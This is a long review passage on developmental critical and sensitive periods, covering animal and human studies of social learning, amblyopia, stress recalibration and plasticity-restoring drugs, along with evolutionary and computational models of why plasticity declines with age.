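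In mice, part of the sensory system keeps changing after adolescence, which qualifies the idea that plasticity moves on from that system. According to Infobae, a 2026 study from DGIST and Yonsei University in South Korea found that a structure that filters sensory signals on their way to the cortex keeps losing excitatory connections after adolescence, and that the mice become better at telling similar textures apart. Mice without the gene for the protein LRRTM3 did not go through this change and had a poorer sense of touch as adults. The researchers attribute the change partly to a biological program that runs regardless of what the animal has learned. If they are right, a circuit can still be developing without being especially open to experience, and the same may be true of some late changes in the prefrontal cortex.

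### Rats and mice kept alone

Isolation experiments come closer to a proper test because the experimenter can choose the age. Dorothy Einon and Michael Morgan reported in 1977 that rats isolated between about 25 and 45 days of age still behaved abnormally around unfamiliar objects after returning to group living. Group living could reverse the effects of isolation before or after those ages. In later work by the same researchers, an hour of play a day was enough to prevent most of the damage.

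Manabu Makinodan, Gabriel Corfas and colleagues found an even earlier window in mice in 2012. Mice isolated for two weeks, from day 21 to day 35, were less sociable and had poorer working memory and thinner myelin in the prefrontal cortex. Living with other mice for a month afterwards did not reverse these effects. Isolation that began at day 35 did not cause comparable harm.

Both experiments show that the timing of social contact matters. But the window in mice ends about a week after the onset of puberty, before the rise in parvalbumin in the prefrontal cortex. If there is a human equivalent, it might be in late childhood rather than the teenage years.

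### Bedding that smells of company

Nardou and colleagues found a later peak by testing how strongly mice come to prefer a place where they have had company. A mouse first spends 30 minutes in a box with a different type of bedding on each side, and the experimenters record how long it stays on each. It then lives for 24 hours with other mice on one type and for 24 hours alone on the other, before returning to the box for another 30 minutes. Its score is the time it spends on the social bedding in the second test divided by the time it spent there in the first. A mouse that goes from 900 seconds to 1,080 scores 1.2, and one that has formed no preference scores about 1.

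The team tested males of 14 ages, from day 21 to day 112. The preference was strongest at day 42, around sexual maturity, and then declined until day 98, when the team considers the critical period closed. Females showed a similar pattern. How well mice learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine did not change between day 42 and day 98, so the older mice had not simply become worse at learning about places and rewards.

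The hormone oxytocin weakens certain excitatory synapses in the nucleus accumbens, but this effect was much smaller at day 90 than at day 40. The drug MDMA (ecstasy) makes the brain release oxytocin. Adult mice given one dose at day 96 could form the preference again two days later. The effect lasted at least two weeks but was gone by four. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented it, and it did not occur in mice that were alone when they received MDMA. Several other psychedelic drugs also restore the preference.

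The experiment gave the same experience at every age and found the largest effect in adolescence. The hypothesis also requires that what adolescents learn lasts longer, which the experiment did not show. Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* that the age curve explains only 11 percent of the variation in the original scores, so mice of the same age differed greatly.

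Adolescent mice may also simply enjoy company more than adults do, or mind being alone more. Either could give them a stronger preference for the social bedding even if they learned no better than adults. The cocaine test can't rule this out because it involves a different reward. The change in how synapses respond to oxytocin suggests that something about learning is different, but it doesn't show how much of the behavior that difference explains.

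### Risk, peers and rewards

The same ambiguity affects much of the human evidence. In 2005 Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had people play a driving game either alone or with friends watching. Adolescents aged 13 to 16 took many more risks when their friends watched, but the friends had hardly any effect on adults over 24. This shows an age difference in behavior during the game, but nobody measured whether the friends' presence changed the players afterwards. Adolescents could be the age group most sensitive to peers without being more plastic than other people.

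Studies of learning from rewards seem more relevant because they estimate a learning rate. After each choice, the learner updates the value of the chosen option:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose a player values a box that usually wins at 0.75 and another box at 0.5, and the better box then loses once. With α at 0.1, its value drops to 0.675 and the player sensibly stays with it. With α at 0.6, its value drops to 0.3 and the player switches to the worse box because of one chance loss. But if the better box really has stopped winning, the player should switch at once, and with α at 0.1 it takes four losses for the value to fall below 0.5.

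The best learning rate therefore depends on how often the world changes. Kate Nussenbaum and Catherine Hartley reviewed a decade of these studies in 2019 and found that learning rates rose with age in some, fell in others and stayed the same in still others. They suggested that people get better with age at fitting the rate to the task.

In 2022, Maria Eckstein and colleagues gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three different learning tasks. Although the same people did all three, learning rates varied with age differently from task to task. The tendency to choose at random was more consistent across tasks and fell with age. In one task, in which the better of two boxes changed from time to time, those aged 13 to 15 did best. This advantage may be useful at an age when friendships and status change quickly. But a learning rate that depends on the task can't measure how plastic a person's brain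 is, and a high score in one session is little evidence of what the person will retain.

### Social media at 12 and at 19

The best-known claim about sensitive windows in human adolescence concerns social media. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) used annual surveys of 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21. Participants reported their daily use on a five-step scale, from none to seven hours or more, and rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. The analysis compared each person's answers over time to test whether using social media more than usual was followed by lower satisfaction than usual a year later.

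At most ages there was no clear link. The table gives the predicted change in life satisfaction for each step of extra use, with 95 percent confidence intervals, at the ages where there was one, and for girls of 16 as a comparison:

| Age | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.11 (−0.21 to −0.02) | not clear |
| 12 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.07) | not clear |
| 13 | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.01) | not clear |
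| 14 | not clear | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) |
| 15 | not clear | −0.18 (−0.29 to −0.08) |
| 16 | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) | not clear |
| 19 | −0.16 (−0.25 to −0.07) | −0.16 (−0.26 to −0.07) |

If a 12-year-old girl's social media use rises from 1–3 hours a day to 4–6, the model predicts that she will rate her life 0.14 points lower a year later. This effect is small, as Orben and colleagues say. The earlier paper *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) also judged the effects "small at best" and found that they depended on the method of analysis.

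The edges of the windows are less certain than the term "window" suggests. For girls, the estimate at age 13, which is inside the window, is almost the same as the estimate at age 16, which is outside it. Still, a model in which the link varied with age and sex fitted the data much better than one in which it was constant, so the variation is probably not all chance.

Orben and colleagues suspect that puberty explains the earlier windows, because girls reach it sooner than boys, and that leaving home may explain the one at 19. They measured neither. Social media may affect a student more after she moves to a new city because her friends are far away, without any change in her brain. The survey also relied on people's own estimates of their use, and nobody assigned them to use more or less. Another event that year, such as a falling-out with friends, could have both increased a teenager's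 use and made her unhappy.

### Puberty as a second chance

If adolescence brings new plasticity, it could help children whose early years were bad. The best evidence concerns cortisol, a hormone that normally rises when a person faces a stressful task. Many children who have lived in institutions show a blunted response, with little or no rise. *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* (Filetti, Kane-Grade and Gunnar, 2023) reports that in the Bucharest project, children placed in foster care by age two had a normal response in middle childhood, while those placed later and those in the care-as-usual group had a blunted one.

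In *Pubertal stress recalibration reverses the effects of early life stress*, Gunnar, DePasquale and colleagues (2019) followed adopted children who had lived in institutions to see whether puberty changes their cortisol response to stress. The children were 7 to 14 years old at the first of three assessments and 9 to 17 at the last. A nurse recorded each child's stage of puberty, and the child then did a stressful task in the laboratory. As the adopted children went through puberty, their cortisol response grew until it resembled that of children who had always lived with their families. The comparison children's response did not change consistently.

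An earlier study by the same group, *Pubertal Recalibration of Cortisol Reactivity Following Early Life Stress* (DePasquale, Donzella and Gunnar, 2018), found the same difference between adopted children at earlier and later stages of puberty. Filetti and colleagues also describe very similar results from China, among children who stayed in their villages when their parents left to work in the cities.

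Most of the adopted children had been in good homes for years before their response changed, so a better environment was evidently not enough. Experiments on rodents support a special role for puberty. Stress around puberty produces a more reactive hormone system than the same stress in adulthood. Howland (2023), in *Recalibration of the stress response system over adult development*, describes rodents that were overreactive because of stress before birth and became normal after living in enriched cages around adolescence. The same cages made no difference to rodents that had not been stressed. Howland also warns that puberty could make things worse for a child whose home is still harsh or has become so.

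In children, though, puberty, age and time with the new family all advance together. To show that a window opens at puberty and later closes, researchers would need to compare these children with others who reached a good home only after puberty. In 2025 *Long-Term Effects of Adverse Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function* reported that maltreatment in infancy disturbed rhesus monkeys' stress hormones for about a year, but that the effects had gone by the middle of the juvenile period. This recovery came before puberty, so puberty can't have caused it. However, the study measured resting hormone levels and how well the stress-hormone system shuts itself off, and the response to a stressful task may follow a different course.

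A normal cortisol response also doesn't mean that a person has recovered in other ways. The Romanian adoptees in Britain went through puberty in stable homes, yet anxiety and depression increased among those who had experienced long deprivation.

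## Can juvenile plasticity be restored in adults?

Drugs, darkness and injections into the eye have made the visual cortex more plastic in animals past the critical period, but none has become a standard treatment for adults with amblyopia. One reason is that "restoring plasticity" can mean several things. It can mean that an adult circuit changes in response to an experience that would not normally change it, that an animal regains a lost ability, or that a person does. Many of the best-known results, including most of those from deleting genes or injecting enzymes to remove brakes on plasticity in mice, show only that a circuit can change.

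### Making an adult circuit change

In October 2026 Gazeta.Ru reported an experiment in which the sign of success was worse vision in adult mice. Researchers at Wenzhou Medical University in China closed one eye of young mice for a week and compared the proteins in the two halves of the visual cortex. The closure lowered levels of PDE10A, an enzyme that dampens a chemical signal inside neurons, and increased the activity of a protein that switches on genes for remodeling synapses. The same closure had no effect in mice three to four months old.

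The team then gave oral TAK-063, a drug that blocks PDE10A, to adult mice with one eye closed. After a week, the cortex had shifted toward the open eye and the closed eye had lost acuity, as would happen in a young mouse. The drug did not affect the sight of mice with both eyes open. A treatment for amblyopia would have to do the reverse, restoring acuity to an eye deprived since infancy.

It isn't clear how the drug works. The level of PDE10A falls with age, so an excess of the enzyme can't explain why the critical period closes. Axsome Therapeutics (2026), which bought the rights to TAK-063, describes the enzyme as selectively active in the striatum, deep in the brain, so the drug may affect the visual cortex indirectly. More than 360 people have already taken the drug, including patients in a 164-person schizophrenia trial, so researchers could test it for amblyopia sooner than a new drug.

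The age of an "adult" mouse matters in such experiments. In *Age-Dependent Ocular Dominance Plasticity in Adult Mice*, Lehmann and Löwel (2008) closed one eye of untreated mice. Seven days of closure clearly shifted ocular dominance in mice aged 90 to 100 days, but the effect was weaker at 109 to 158 days. In mice older than 208 days, even 14 days of closure produced no shift. A drug that works at three months may be strengthening plasticity that the animal still has, so a stricter test would use mice older than seven months.

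Many other treatments make the adult visual cortex of rodents more plastic. *Visual Cortex Plasticity* attributes the effects of darkness, enriched cages, restricted food and the antidepressant fluoxetine to a fall in inhibition relative to excitation. Valproate, an epilepsy drug that also makes some genes more accessible, restored a full shift in ocular dominance in adult mice, according to *Remodeling of retrotransposon elements during epigenetic induction of adult visual cortical plasticity*.

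The adult human visual cortex also remains changeable. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Study Reveals Dual Mechanisms Driving Rapid Ocular Dominance Plasticity in Adult Brain* (2025) reports that covering one of an adult's eyes for a few hours improves that eye's function. This is the opposite of the effect in kittens, where the covered eye would lose function.

### Psychedelics and the social window in mice

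In 2019 Nardou and colleagues had found that a dose of MDMA allowed adult mice to learn again to prefer bedding they associated with company. In 2023 they tested four more drugs that alter perception or consciousness. All of them restored this learning, for periods roughly in line with how long each drug's immediate effects last in people:

| Drug | Immediate effects in people | Latest test at which mice still showed the learning |
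|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 days |
| Psilocybin | 3 to 6 hours | 2 weeks |
| MDMA | 3 to 6 hours | 2 weeks |
| LSD | 8 to 10 hours | 3 weeks |
| Ibogaine | 36 to 72 hours | 4 weeks, the longest interval tested |

Cocaine did not have this effect, so being rewarding is not enough for a drug to produce it. If the pattern holds, companies that try to shorten or remove the psychedelic experience might also lose the effect on plasticity. But the pattern rests on only five drugs, and it compares the length of the experience in humans with the length of the window in mice.

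Blocking a particular serotonin receptor stopped psilocybin and LSD from working, but not MDMA or ketamine, so Nardou and colleagues looked for a later effect that all the drugs share. They found that oxytocin could again weaken certain synapses in the nucleus accumbens, as it does in adolescent mice. The team proposes that the drugs restore the ability of synapses to change, and that the mouse's social setting then determines what it learns. Mice with an open window also differed from other mice in the activity of several dozen genes. Many of these genes are involved in the extracellular matrix, the material between cells that includes perineuronal nets. This suggests a connection with the brakes on plasticity in visual cortex, but the team didn't show that changes in the matrix reopen the window.

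A larger experiment has since failed to find the effect of psilocybin. In 2025 Odilia Lu, Robert Malenka and colleagues reported on five laboratories that had run the same tests, with about 200 mice in each experiment. Psilocybin had clear immediate effects on behavior, but the laboratories could not detect any change in social reward learning. This result covers only one drug at one dose, so it doesn't rule out an effect of MDMA or ibogaine. But it weakens the general claim about psychedelics, especially as mice of the same age varied so much in the original experiments.

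The mice had grown up with company and formed a weaker preference as adults, but they had not lost an ability they needed. So even if the finding holds, it doesn't show whether a psychedelic could help an animal that had missed company in early life.

### Restoring sight in animals

Fluoxetine passed this harder test in rats. In 2008 José Fernando Maya Vetencourt, Lamberto Maffei and colleagues raised rats with one eye closed, then gave them the drug as adults, opened the deprived eye and closed the good one. The deprived eye regained normal acuity. It did not in rats that had the same eye switch without fluoxetine.

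Darkness has worked less consistently. Kevin Duffy and Donald Mitchell reported in 2013 that ten days in complete darkness allowed kittens about three months old to regain normal acuity in a deprived eye within about a week of returning to the light. In 2018, they and a colleague found that similar periods of darkness did not restore plasticity in adult cats. Erchova, Vasalauskaite and colleagues (*Enhancement of visual cortex plasticity by dark exposure*, 2017) closed one eye of young mice for a month, then kept the mice in the dark for a week. Their ocular dominance recovered slightly faster than that of mice kept in normal lighting, but both groups had reached a similar level after three weeks.

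Tetrodotoxin, the poison that blocks nerve impulses, offers a way to silence only the good eye. The idea came partly from patients. Some adults with amblyopia begin to see better with the weak eye after injury or disease destroys the good one. There are two possible explanations:

- The good eye may have been suppressing signals from the weak eye. If so, the weak eye should improve at once when the good eye goes silent, and get worse again when it recovers.
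- The silence may let the weak eye's synapses grow stronger. If so, the improvement should remain after the good eye recovers.

Fong, Duffy and colleagues tested these explanations in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* (2021) by temporarily silencing the good eye. They closed one eye of each mouse from day 26 to day 47, which roughly halved the cortex's response to that eye. They then reopened it and injected tetrodotoxin once into the good eye of some mice. In these mice, the response to the deprived eye rose to a normal level and stayed there for weeks after the good eye had recovered. This result favors stronger synapses over a temporary release from suppression as the explanation.

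Another group of mice had the good eye sutured shut for a week, which resembles wearing a patch. Their response to the deprived eye also rose, but the gain soon faded. The difference may arise because a closed eye still sends random signals, while a silenced eye sends none. Fong and colleagues suggest that silencing the eye temporarily reduces inhibition or makes cortical cells more excitable, so that synapses normally too weak to change can strengthen.

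The experimenters also closed one eye in four cats for three weeks, then silenced the other eye for eight to ten days. Responses to the two eyes became balanced again and stayed that way for many weeks. In the three cats whose brains they examined, the relay cells that shrink when an eye is closed had returned to normal size.

These results are stronger than most because they hold in two species and last after the treatment ends. However, the team measured the cortex's responses and did not formally test acuity. The kittens used their eyes to get around, but that doesn't show how much detail they could see. They were also no older than about nine weeks when treatment began. Fong and colleagues define the end of the critical period as the age when closing the good eye stops being an effective treatment. But closing an eye for the first time can still harm a kitten's vision at nine weeks, so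 these kittens were still more plastic than normal adults.

In *Investigation of the efficacy and safety of retinal inactivation as a treatment*, Hogan, DiCostanzo and colleagues (2023) later studied safety in 15 cats and found that silencing an eye did not change its length or focus, or slow the animals' growth. They also compared six deprived cats that had the good eye silenced with four that had it closed for a similar time. The cats with the silenced eye recovered better, even though they were older when treatment began. These cats came from the same colony and had taken part in the group's earlier experiments, so the study isn't an independent replication.

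Silencing does affect the brain's connections with the good eye. In *Loss and recovery of neurofilament in the cat lateral geniculate nucleus*, De Paola, Jones and colleagues (2026) silenced one eye for ten days and then measured neurofilament, a protein that helps neurons keep their structure. In cats first treated at four to six weeks of age, the density of cells containing the protein was 66 percent lower in the relay layers serving the silenced eye than in those serving the other eye. The difference was 48 percent in cats treated at ten weeks and 26 percent in those treated at 17 to 22 weeks. The treatment may therefore be less disruptive at the older ages when patients would most need it. In three cats that had both eyes open after the treatment, the protein recovered almost completely.

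Children born with a cataract in one eye have the most to gain. Duffy, Bear and colleagues (2023), in *Human deprivation amblyopia*, report that even with excellent care in a large American trial, such children reached an average acuity of only 20/160 in that eye, meaning it saw at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 160. Amblyopia trials have mostly excluded these children because their prospects are so poor. But injecting the only eye that sees well is a serious risk, and the evidence from cats can't show how large it is in people.

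### Trials in people

Drugs that work in rodents have been disappointing in amblyopia patients. Small groups and missing placebos also limit what the trials can show:

| Drug and year published | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levodopa plus patching, 2015 | 139 children aged 7–12 | Placebo plus patching | Gained 5.2 letters on an eye chart, against 3.8; not a reliable difference |
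| Donepezil plus letter training, 2017 | 9 adults | 6 adults trained earlier without the drug | No greater improvement, and slower learning |
| Fluoxetine plus a binocular game, 2018 | 42 adults | Placebo plus the game | Gained 0.17 logMAR, against 0.19 |
| Citalopram plus patching, 2019 | 7 adults | The same adults on placebo plus patching | No clear difference |
| Donepezil, with patching for those under 18, 2023 | 16 people aged 9–37 | Nobody | Gained an average of 1.2 lines |

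Levodopa raises dopamine, donepezil raises acetylcholine, and citalopram is an antidepressant similar to fluoxetine. In the fluoxetine trial, both groups improved by nearly two lines on an eye chart, so adults with amblyopia can benefit from training, but fluoxetine added no benefit. An Iranian trial published in 2019 did favor fluoxetine, in patients aged 10 to 40 who also wore a patch. The more hopeful donepezil result is hard to interpret without a placebo group, because people often do better on an eye chart the second time and the younger participants also wore patches. The gains did last at least ten weeks after participants stopped taking the drug.

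The disappointing results may be partly due to the choice of animals. Duffy and colleagues point out that a mouse's primary visual cortex is about 0.5 percent the area of a human's. In rodents, researchers have produced amblyopia only by depriving one eye of vision, whereas most patients have a squint or unequal focus between the eyes. Duffy and colleagues recommend confirming any promising result in a second species, ideally a monkey, before relying on it.

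The best-known attempt to reopen a critical period in people concerned absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without a reference note. Few people have it, and those who do nearly always began musical training early in childhood. In 2013 Judit Gervain, Hensch and colleagues gave 24 young men with little or no musical training either valproate or a placebo for about two weeks. During the second week, the men practiced matching notes with people's names. They then tried to name 18 notes from six categories, so guessing would give 3 correct answers on average. The men got about 5 right on valproate, compared with about 3.5 on placebo.

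A musician with absolute pitch would get nearly all of them right, so the men had not acquired the ability. Valproate also helped only in the first half of the trial, and not after the groups switched treatments and learned a new set of names, perhaps because the first set interfered with the second. The trial is weak evidence that a drug can improve one kind of learning, and weaker evidence that it reopened a critical period. To show that it did, researchers would have to find that the drug helped much more with absolute pitch than with skills that adults learn easily. Valproate can also damage the liver and cause birth defects, which makes it a poor choice for healthy people who want to learn music.

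Much larger trials have tested fluoxetine in stroke patients, who often have to relearn lost movement or speech with the undamaged parts of the brain. In 2011 a French trial with 118 patients found that those who took the drug for three months recovered more movement than those on placebo. Three later trials, FOCUS (3,127 patients), AFFINITY (1,280) and EFFECTS (1,500), did not find that it improved patients' ability to live independently after six months, and patients on fluoxetine broke more bones.

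A Canadian trial called CAMAROS is testing another possible brake, a receptor called CCR5. This receptor becomes more abundant in neurons after a stroke, and blocking it helped mice recover movement. The trial planned to give 120 stroke patients an exercise program along with either a placebo or maraviroc, an HIV drug that blocks CCR5. Gül Dölen, who led the research on psychedelics and social learning, has proposed combining psychedelics with stroke rehabilitation.

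### Nets and memory

Removing a brake can also put an animal's existing knowledge at risk or make new learning less secure. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla, Andreas Lüthi and colleagues studied mice that had learned to fear a sound because a shock followed it. If the sound is then played many times without a shock, an adult mouse stops freezing, but its fear can return after some time or in a different place. In very young mice the same procedure seems to erase the fear permanently. The procedure stops having this effect at about the age when perineuronal nets form in the amygdala.

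The team used chondroitinase to dissolve the nets in the amygdala of adult mice before the mice learned the fear. The procedure now removed the fear permanently, as it does in young mice. Dissolving the nets after the fear had formed did not have this effect. The nets therefore seem to act while a memory forms, making it resistant to later erasure. Dissolving them beforehand could help someone avoid a lasting trauma, but would be unwelcome for most other memories.

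Nets do not always help memory. *Depletion of perineuronal nets enhances recognition memory and long-term depression* found that mice remembered objects for longer after the nets were dissolved in their perirhinal cortex, an area important for recognizing objects. The benefit faded over time, probably as the nets grew back. In *Enhanced cognitive flexibility in reversal learning*, Happel, Niekisch and colleagues (2014) broke down the extracellular matrix in the auditory cortex of adult gerbils that had learned to respond differently to two sounds. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the sounds, the treated gerbils learned the new rule better than untreated ones. The treated gerbils did not forget the original rule if training on it continued.

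A University of Maryland study of the same species and brain region found the opposite effect on learning. In *Experience-dependent modulation of extracellular matrix integrity supports perceptual skill learning and memory* (2026), Melissa Caras and colleagues trained gerbils to detect increasingly subtle fluctuations in a sound, then examined the brains of different groups at different times after a session. The matrix in the auditory cortex broke down within hours of training and returned to normal within a day. This cycle weakened as training continued and disappeared once the gerbils stopped improving.

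The researchers then injected chondroitinase into the auditory cortex. Gerbils injected before training learned more slowly. According to the University of Maryland's *Scientists Discover a Brain Cycle That May Explain Why Learning Eventually Stalls* (2026), the impairment was greater when the enzyme had broken down more of the matrix. Gerbils injected after training kept some of their skill but performed less well. Caras concludes that the matrix "seems to be needed both to learn and to hold onto what's learned."

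This is hard to fit with the idea that the matrix is only a brake, since removing a brake should speed up learning. The timing may explain this. Normal training loosens the matrix for some hours and lets it rebuild before the next session, whereas chondroitinase leaves it damaged for days or weeks. In a hypothetical example, a gerbil improves by 10 points in each session and normally keeps 9 of them overnight, so it is 45 points better after five sessions. If the enzyme raises the gain to 12 points but the gerbil keeps only 5, it is only 25 points better after five sessions, even though its cortex changed more in each one.

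The numbers are invented, but they show how a circuit can become easier to change and yet worse at learning. They may also explain why the results differ between tasks. A gerbil that has to swap two responses benefits from losing an old association, while one learning to hear finer differences has to build on what it learned the day before. Happel and colleagues also used a different enzyme. Chondroitinase reduces the firing of PV interneurons even in mice without nets, so some of the slower learning in Maryland may not have been caused by the loss of the matrix.

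Old rats provide another example of unhelpful plasticity. *A Brain without Brakes* reports that inhibition in the rats' auditory cortex declines with age, and that the cortex then changes more easily in response to sounds they merely happen to hear. Twelve old rats needed an average of 11.9 sessions to learn to tell two tones apart, compared with 8.4 for eight young adults. Aging changes much else in the brain, so the loss of inhibition may not be the only cause of their slower learning.

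### The experience that has to follow

A plastic circuit changes according to the input it receives, so a treatment that restores plasticity can help only if useful experience follows. With extra plasticity, covering the good eye can restore the weak eye's connections, but covering the weak eye can remove more of them.

In 2011 Nina Karpova, Eero Castrén and colleagues tested the effects of a drug and of experience on mice that had learned to fear a sound. They gave the mice fluoxetine, repeated exposure to the sound without a shock, both, or neither. Only the mice that received both had a lasting loss of fear. Most of the human amblyopia trials also combined a drug with patching or training, so a lack of relevant experience can't fully explain their poor results. That explanation fits the large stroke trials better, because they left rehabilitation to each patient's usual care.

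The wrong experience can do harm. In 2009 Guillermo García-Alías, James Fawcett and colleagues treated rats with injured spinal cords with chondroitinase, which helps nerve fibers grow new branches. Rats that practiced reaching for food pellets became much better at using their paws. Rats that instead exercised in a large cage with ladders and ramps walked better, but became worse at reaching than rats that had received no rehabilitation.

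## Why would a learner become less plastic with age?

Deleting the gene for a single protein can make an adult mouse's visual cortex more plastic, so wear and tear can't fully explain the decline in plasticity. The adult brain actively prevents some changes, even though learning is useful at any age. According to *What do evolutionary models teach us about sensitive periods in psychological development?*, many psychologists and biologists regard sensitive periods as by-products of development. Others think the decline is useful, either because a learner that already has plenty of evidence should change less or because natural selection has timed the decline to suit the species.

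### Accumulated evidence

The more a learner already knows, the less any single experience should change its estimate. Suppose a young bird is working out how often red berries are good to eat. It starts with a prior, which is its estimate before any new evidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for this purpose. One convenient kind of prior, written Beta(a, b), works like a record of a good berries and b bad ones:

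chance of a good berry = a / (a + b)

A young bird that starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior estimates the chance that a berry is good at 0.50. Eating one good berry adds 1 to the first parameter and raises the estimate to 2/3, or 0.67. An older bird with Beta(50, 50) also starts at 0.50, but the same berry raises its estimate only to 51/101, or 0.505. The young bird's estimate moves more than 30 times as far, though both birds use the same rule and neither has a biological timer.

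If this is why plasticity declines, animals deprived of useful evidence should stay plastic for longer. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, list several that do, including the finches raised without a tutor and rat pups raised in continuous white noise, whose auditory cortex specialized late. The pups heard plenty of sound but could learn little from it, so information seems to matter as well as stimulation.

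Evidence should also have more effect when it contradicts what the learner expects. In 2018 Judy Stamps and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing data on fruit fly larvae given electric shocks together with a fruity smell. The larvae that had liked the smell most lost the most interest in it, but they also had the most interest to lose. The experiment can't show a sensitive period because it did not vary the age at which larvae received the shocks.

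A more serious weakness of the theory is that it can't explain why an early experience has a permanent effect, though it can explain why each new experience changes a learner less. If the world doesn't change, Bayes' rule gives the same final estimate whatever order the evidence comes in. The bird ends up with the same estimate after ten good berries and ten bad ones, whichever it eats first. Early experience changes the estimate more at the time, but it has no more influence on the final estimate than later experience does. By this reasoning, the monkey that had one eye closed for only nine days should have recovered almost completely over the next four years, but it did not.

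### A world that changes

The berry calculation assumes that the share of good berries stays the same. If it changes, old evidence goes out of date, and the bird should keep some plasticity however many berries it has eaten. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects, updates an estimate in the same way as the rule for learning from rewards, but it also calculates the best learning rate:

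K = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)

K, the Kalman gain, is the learning rate. P is its uncertainty after the previous observation, Q is the uncertainty that changes in the world have added since then, and R is the noise in a single observation. Each observation reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K) × (P + Q). If R is 1 and P + Q starts at 1, the gain develops like this:

| Observation | World never changes (Q = 0) | World changes slowly (Q = 0.05) | World changes fast (Q = 0.5) |
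|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 10th | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 100th | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the slowly changing world, the learner is most plastic at the start but never stops learning, as in a sensitive period. In the fast-changing world, the learner has no sensitive period.

If the world changes suddenly, a learner that notices the change should become more plastic for a while. Frankenhuis and Walasek speculate that this happens to people who move to a new school or neighborhood, where their old predictions start to fail.

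Permanent effects of early experience are even harder to explain in a changing world. With the gain at 0.20, an observation made 20 steps ago contributes only about 0.2 percent of the current estimate.

### Building a body on uncertain information

Early experience can have permanent effects if an animal acts on it in ways it can't undo. Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2011), in *Balancing sampling and specialization*, modeled an animal that builds its body step by step to suit its surroundings. The animal can't build while it gathers cues, which are imperfect signs of what those surroundings are like. It may build the wrong body if it commits at once, or learn which body it needs too late to finish building it.

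*Individual differences in developmental plasticity may result from stochastic sampling* (2011), by the same two researchers, points out that some animals in such a model stop learning earlier than others by luck. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and each cue is right three times in four. An animal whose first two cues agree can be 90 percent sure of its environment and might start building the traits that suit it. If the cues disagree, it is still at 50 percent and should keep looking.

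In models of this kind, when the environment stays the same throughout development, plasticity is usually greatest at the start and may later fall to zero. *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022) models an environment that switches between two states, such as one rich in seeds and one rich in fruit. In each of ten periods of youth, the animal receives a free cue about the environment, then either waits or takes one irreversible step toward a body suited to seeds or to fruit. Adults can't change, and those whose bodies better match the conditions they meet have more offspring. The researchers calculated the best choices by starting with the last period of youth and working backwards to birth.

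They then measured plasticity by separating simulated identical twins at different ages, giving them opposite cues from then on and comparing their adult bodies. A larger difference between the twins meant greater plasticity at the age of separation.

The best timing for plasticity depended on how often the environment switched between states. With frequent switches, plasticity usually peaked at the end of youth, because the latest cues were the best guide to adult conditions. When switches were rare, the peak could come early, halfway through or late in youth, depending on how reliable the cues were and whether one state was more common. If one state was more common, and either the cues were poor or adulthood was long, the best strategy was to ignore experience and build for the common state. But whenever learning was worthwhile, some plasticity remained at the end of youth.

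Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, also found that plasticity can peak in the middle of development if cues become more reliable with age. This could apply to adolescence, because attention from other people is probably a better guide to a teenager's prospects of finding a mate than to a baby's.

Natural selection can change how plastic a species is. Male soapberry bugs in Oklahoma, where storms make the ratio of males to females unpredictable, guard their mates more closely when they have more rivals. In Florida, where the ratio is stable, males don't change how closely they guard, even when experimenters vary the ratio.

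There is less evidence that selection sets the timing. In male bulb mites, size at the last juvenile stage determines whether they become fighters or harmless "scramblers", which fits the idea of a late window. Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis, in *The evolution of sensitive periods beyond early ontogeny*, also describe an experiment in which researchers raised genetically identical fish, Amazon mollies, in nearly identical safe tanks. The fish were expected to be most plastic at the start, but their plasticity rose over the first weeks. The researchers suggested that the fish had evolved to expect danger and became less certain when they found none.

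That may be right, but nobody can observe what a species has evolved to expect, so it is easy to make the theory fit the result by choosing a suitable expectation. A stronger test would be to breed animals for many generations under different conditions and see whether the predicted windows evolve. Researchers have bred fruit flies that evolved to be better at learning where to lay their eggs, but as far as Walasek and colleagues know, nobody has done a similar experiment on sensitive periods.

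### Entrenchment

Michael Thomas and Mark Johnson modeled sensitive periods in artificial networks in 2006 and described how earlier learning can occupy or stabilize connections that later learning also needs.

The arithmetic of an older type of artificial unit shows one way that this can happen. The unit's output, y, lies between 0 and 1 on an S-shaped curve, and training changes its weights in proportion to

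error × y × (1 − y)

Suppose a new task requires an output of 0, and a unit changes at a rate proportional to error × output × (1 − output). For an uncommitted unit with an output of 0.5, this product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A unit that earlier training has pushed to 0.99 has almost twice the error, but its product is only 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0098, so it changes about a thirteenth as fast. Many modern networks use other units or error formulas that avoid this problem.

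Entrenchment makes the order of experience matter, so it can explain lasting effects. Unlike accumulated evidence, it could also slow learning on a new task. Knowing a lot about berries gives a bird no reason to learn slowly about nests, but entrenchment could slow it if both kinds of learning rely on the same connections.

Entrenchment may make a second language harder to learn, but it can't explain why a first language is hard to learn late. If entrenchment were the main cause of critical periods, someone who had learned nothing relevant in childhood should learn easily later. Yet among deaf people who started signing late, those who already knew English did better than those born deaf, although they had far more earlier language learning that could interfere.

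### Stable inputs and the cost of plasticity

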